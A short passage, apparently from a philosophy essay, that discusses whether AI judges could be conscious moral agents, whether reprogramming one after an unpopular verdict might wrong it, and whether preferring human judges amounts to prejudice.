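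Developers might also have good reason to keep the asymmetries. Semler notes that creating moral agents without welfare may be desirable, since people can use them as tools. A conscious AI judge could suffer from sentencing people all day, and a court that reprogrammed it after an unpopular verdict might wrong it. Making AI conscious would remove one objection to its decisions but raise the question of whether people could fairly require it to make them.

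The objections based on relationships depend less on engineering. An AI might gain the right capacities long before any law gave it duties and protections like those people have, and Owen could reasonably prefer a human judge in the meantime. A bare preference for humans would never end, because no improvement could make an AI system human. Nothing the system did or felt could count in its favour, which is a large part of why the preference looks like prejudice.
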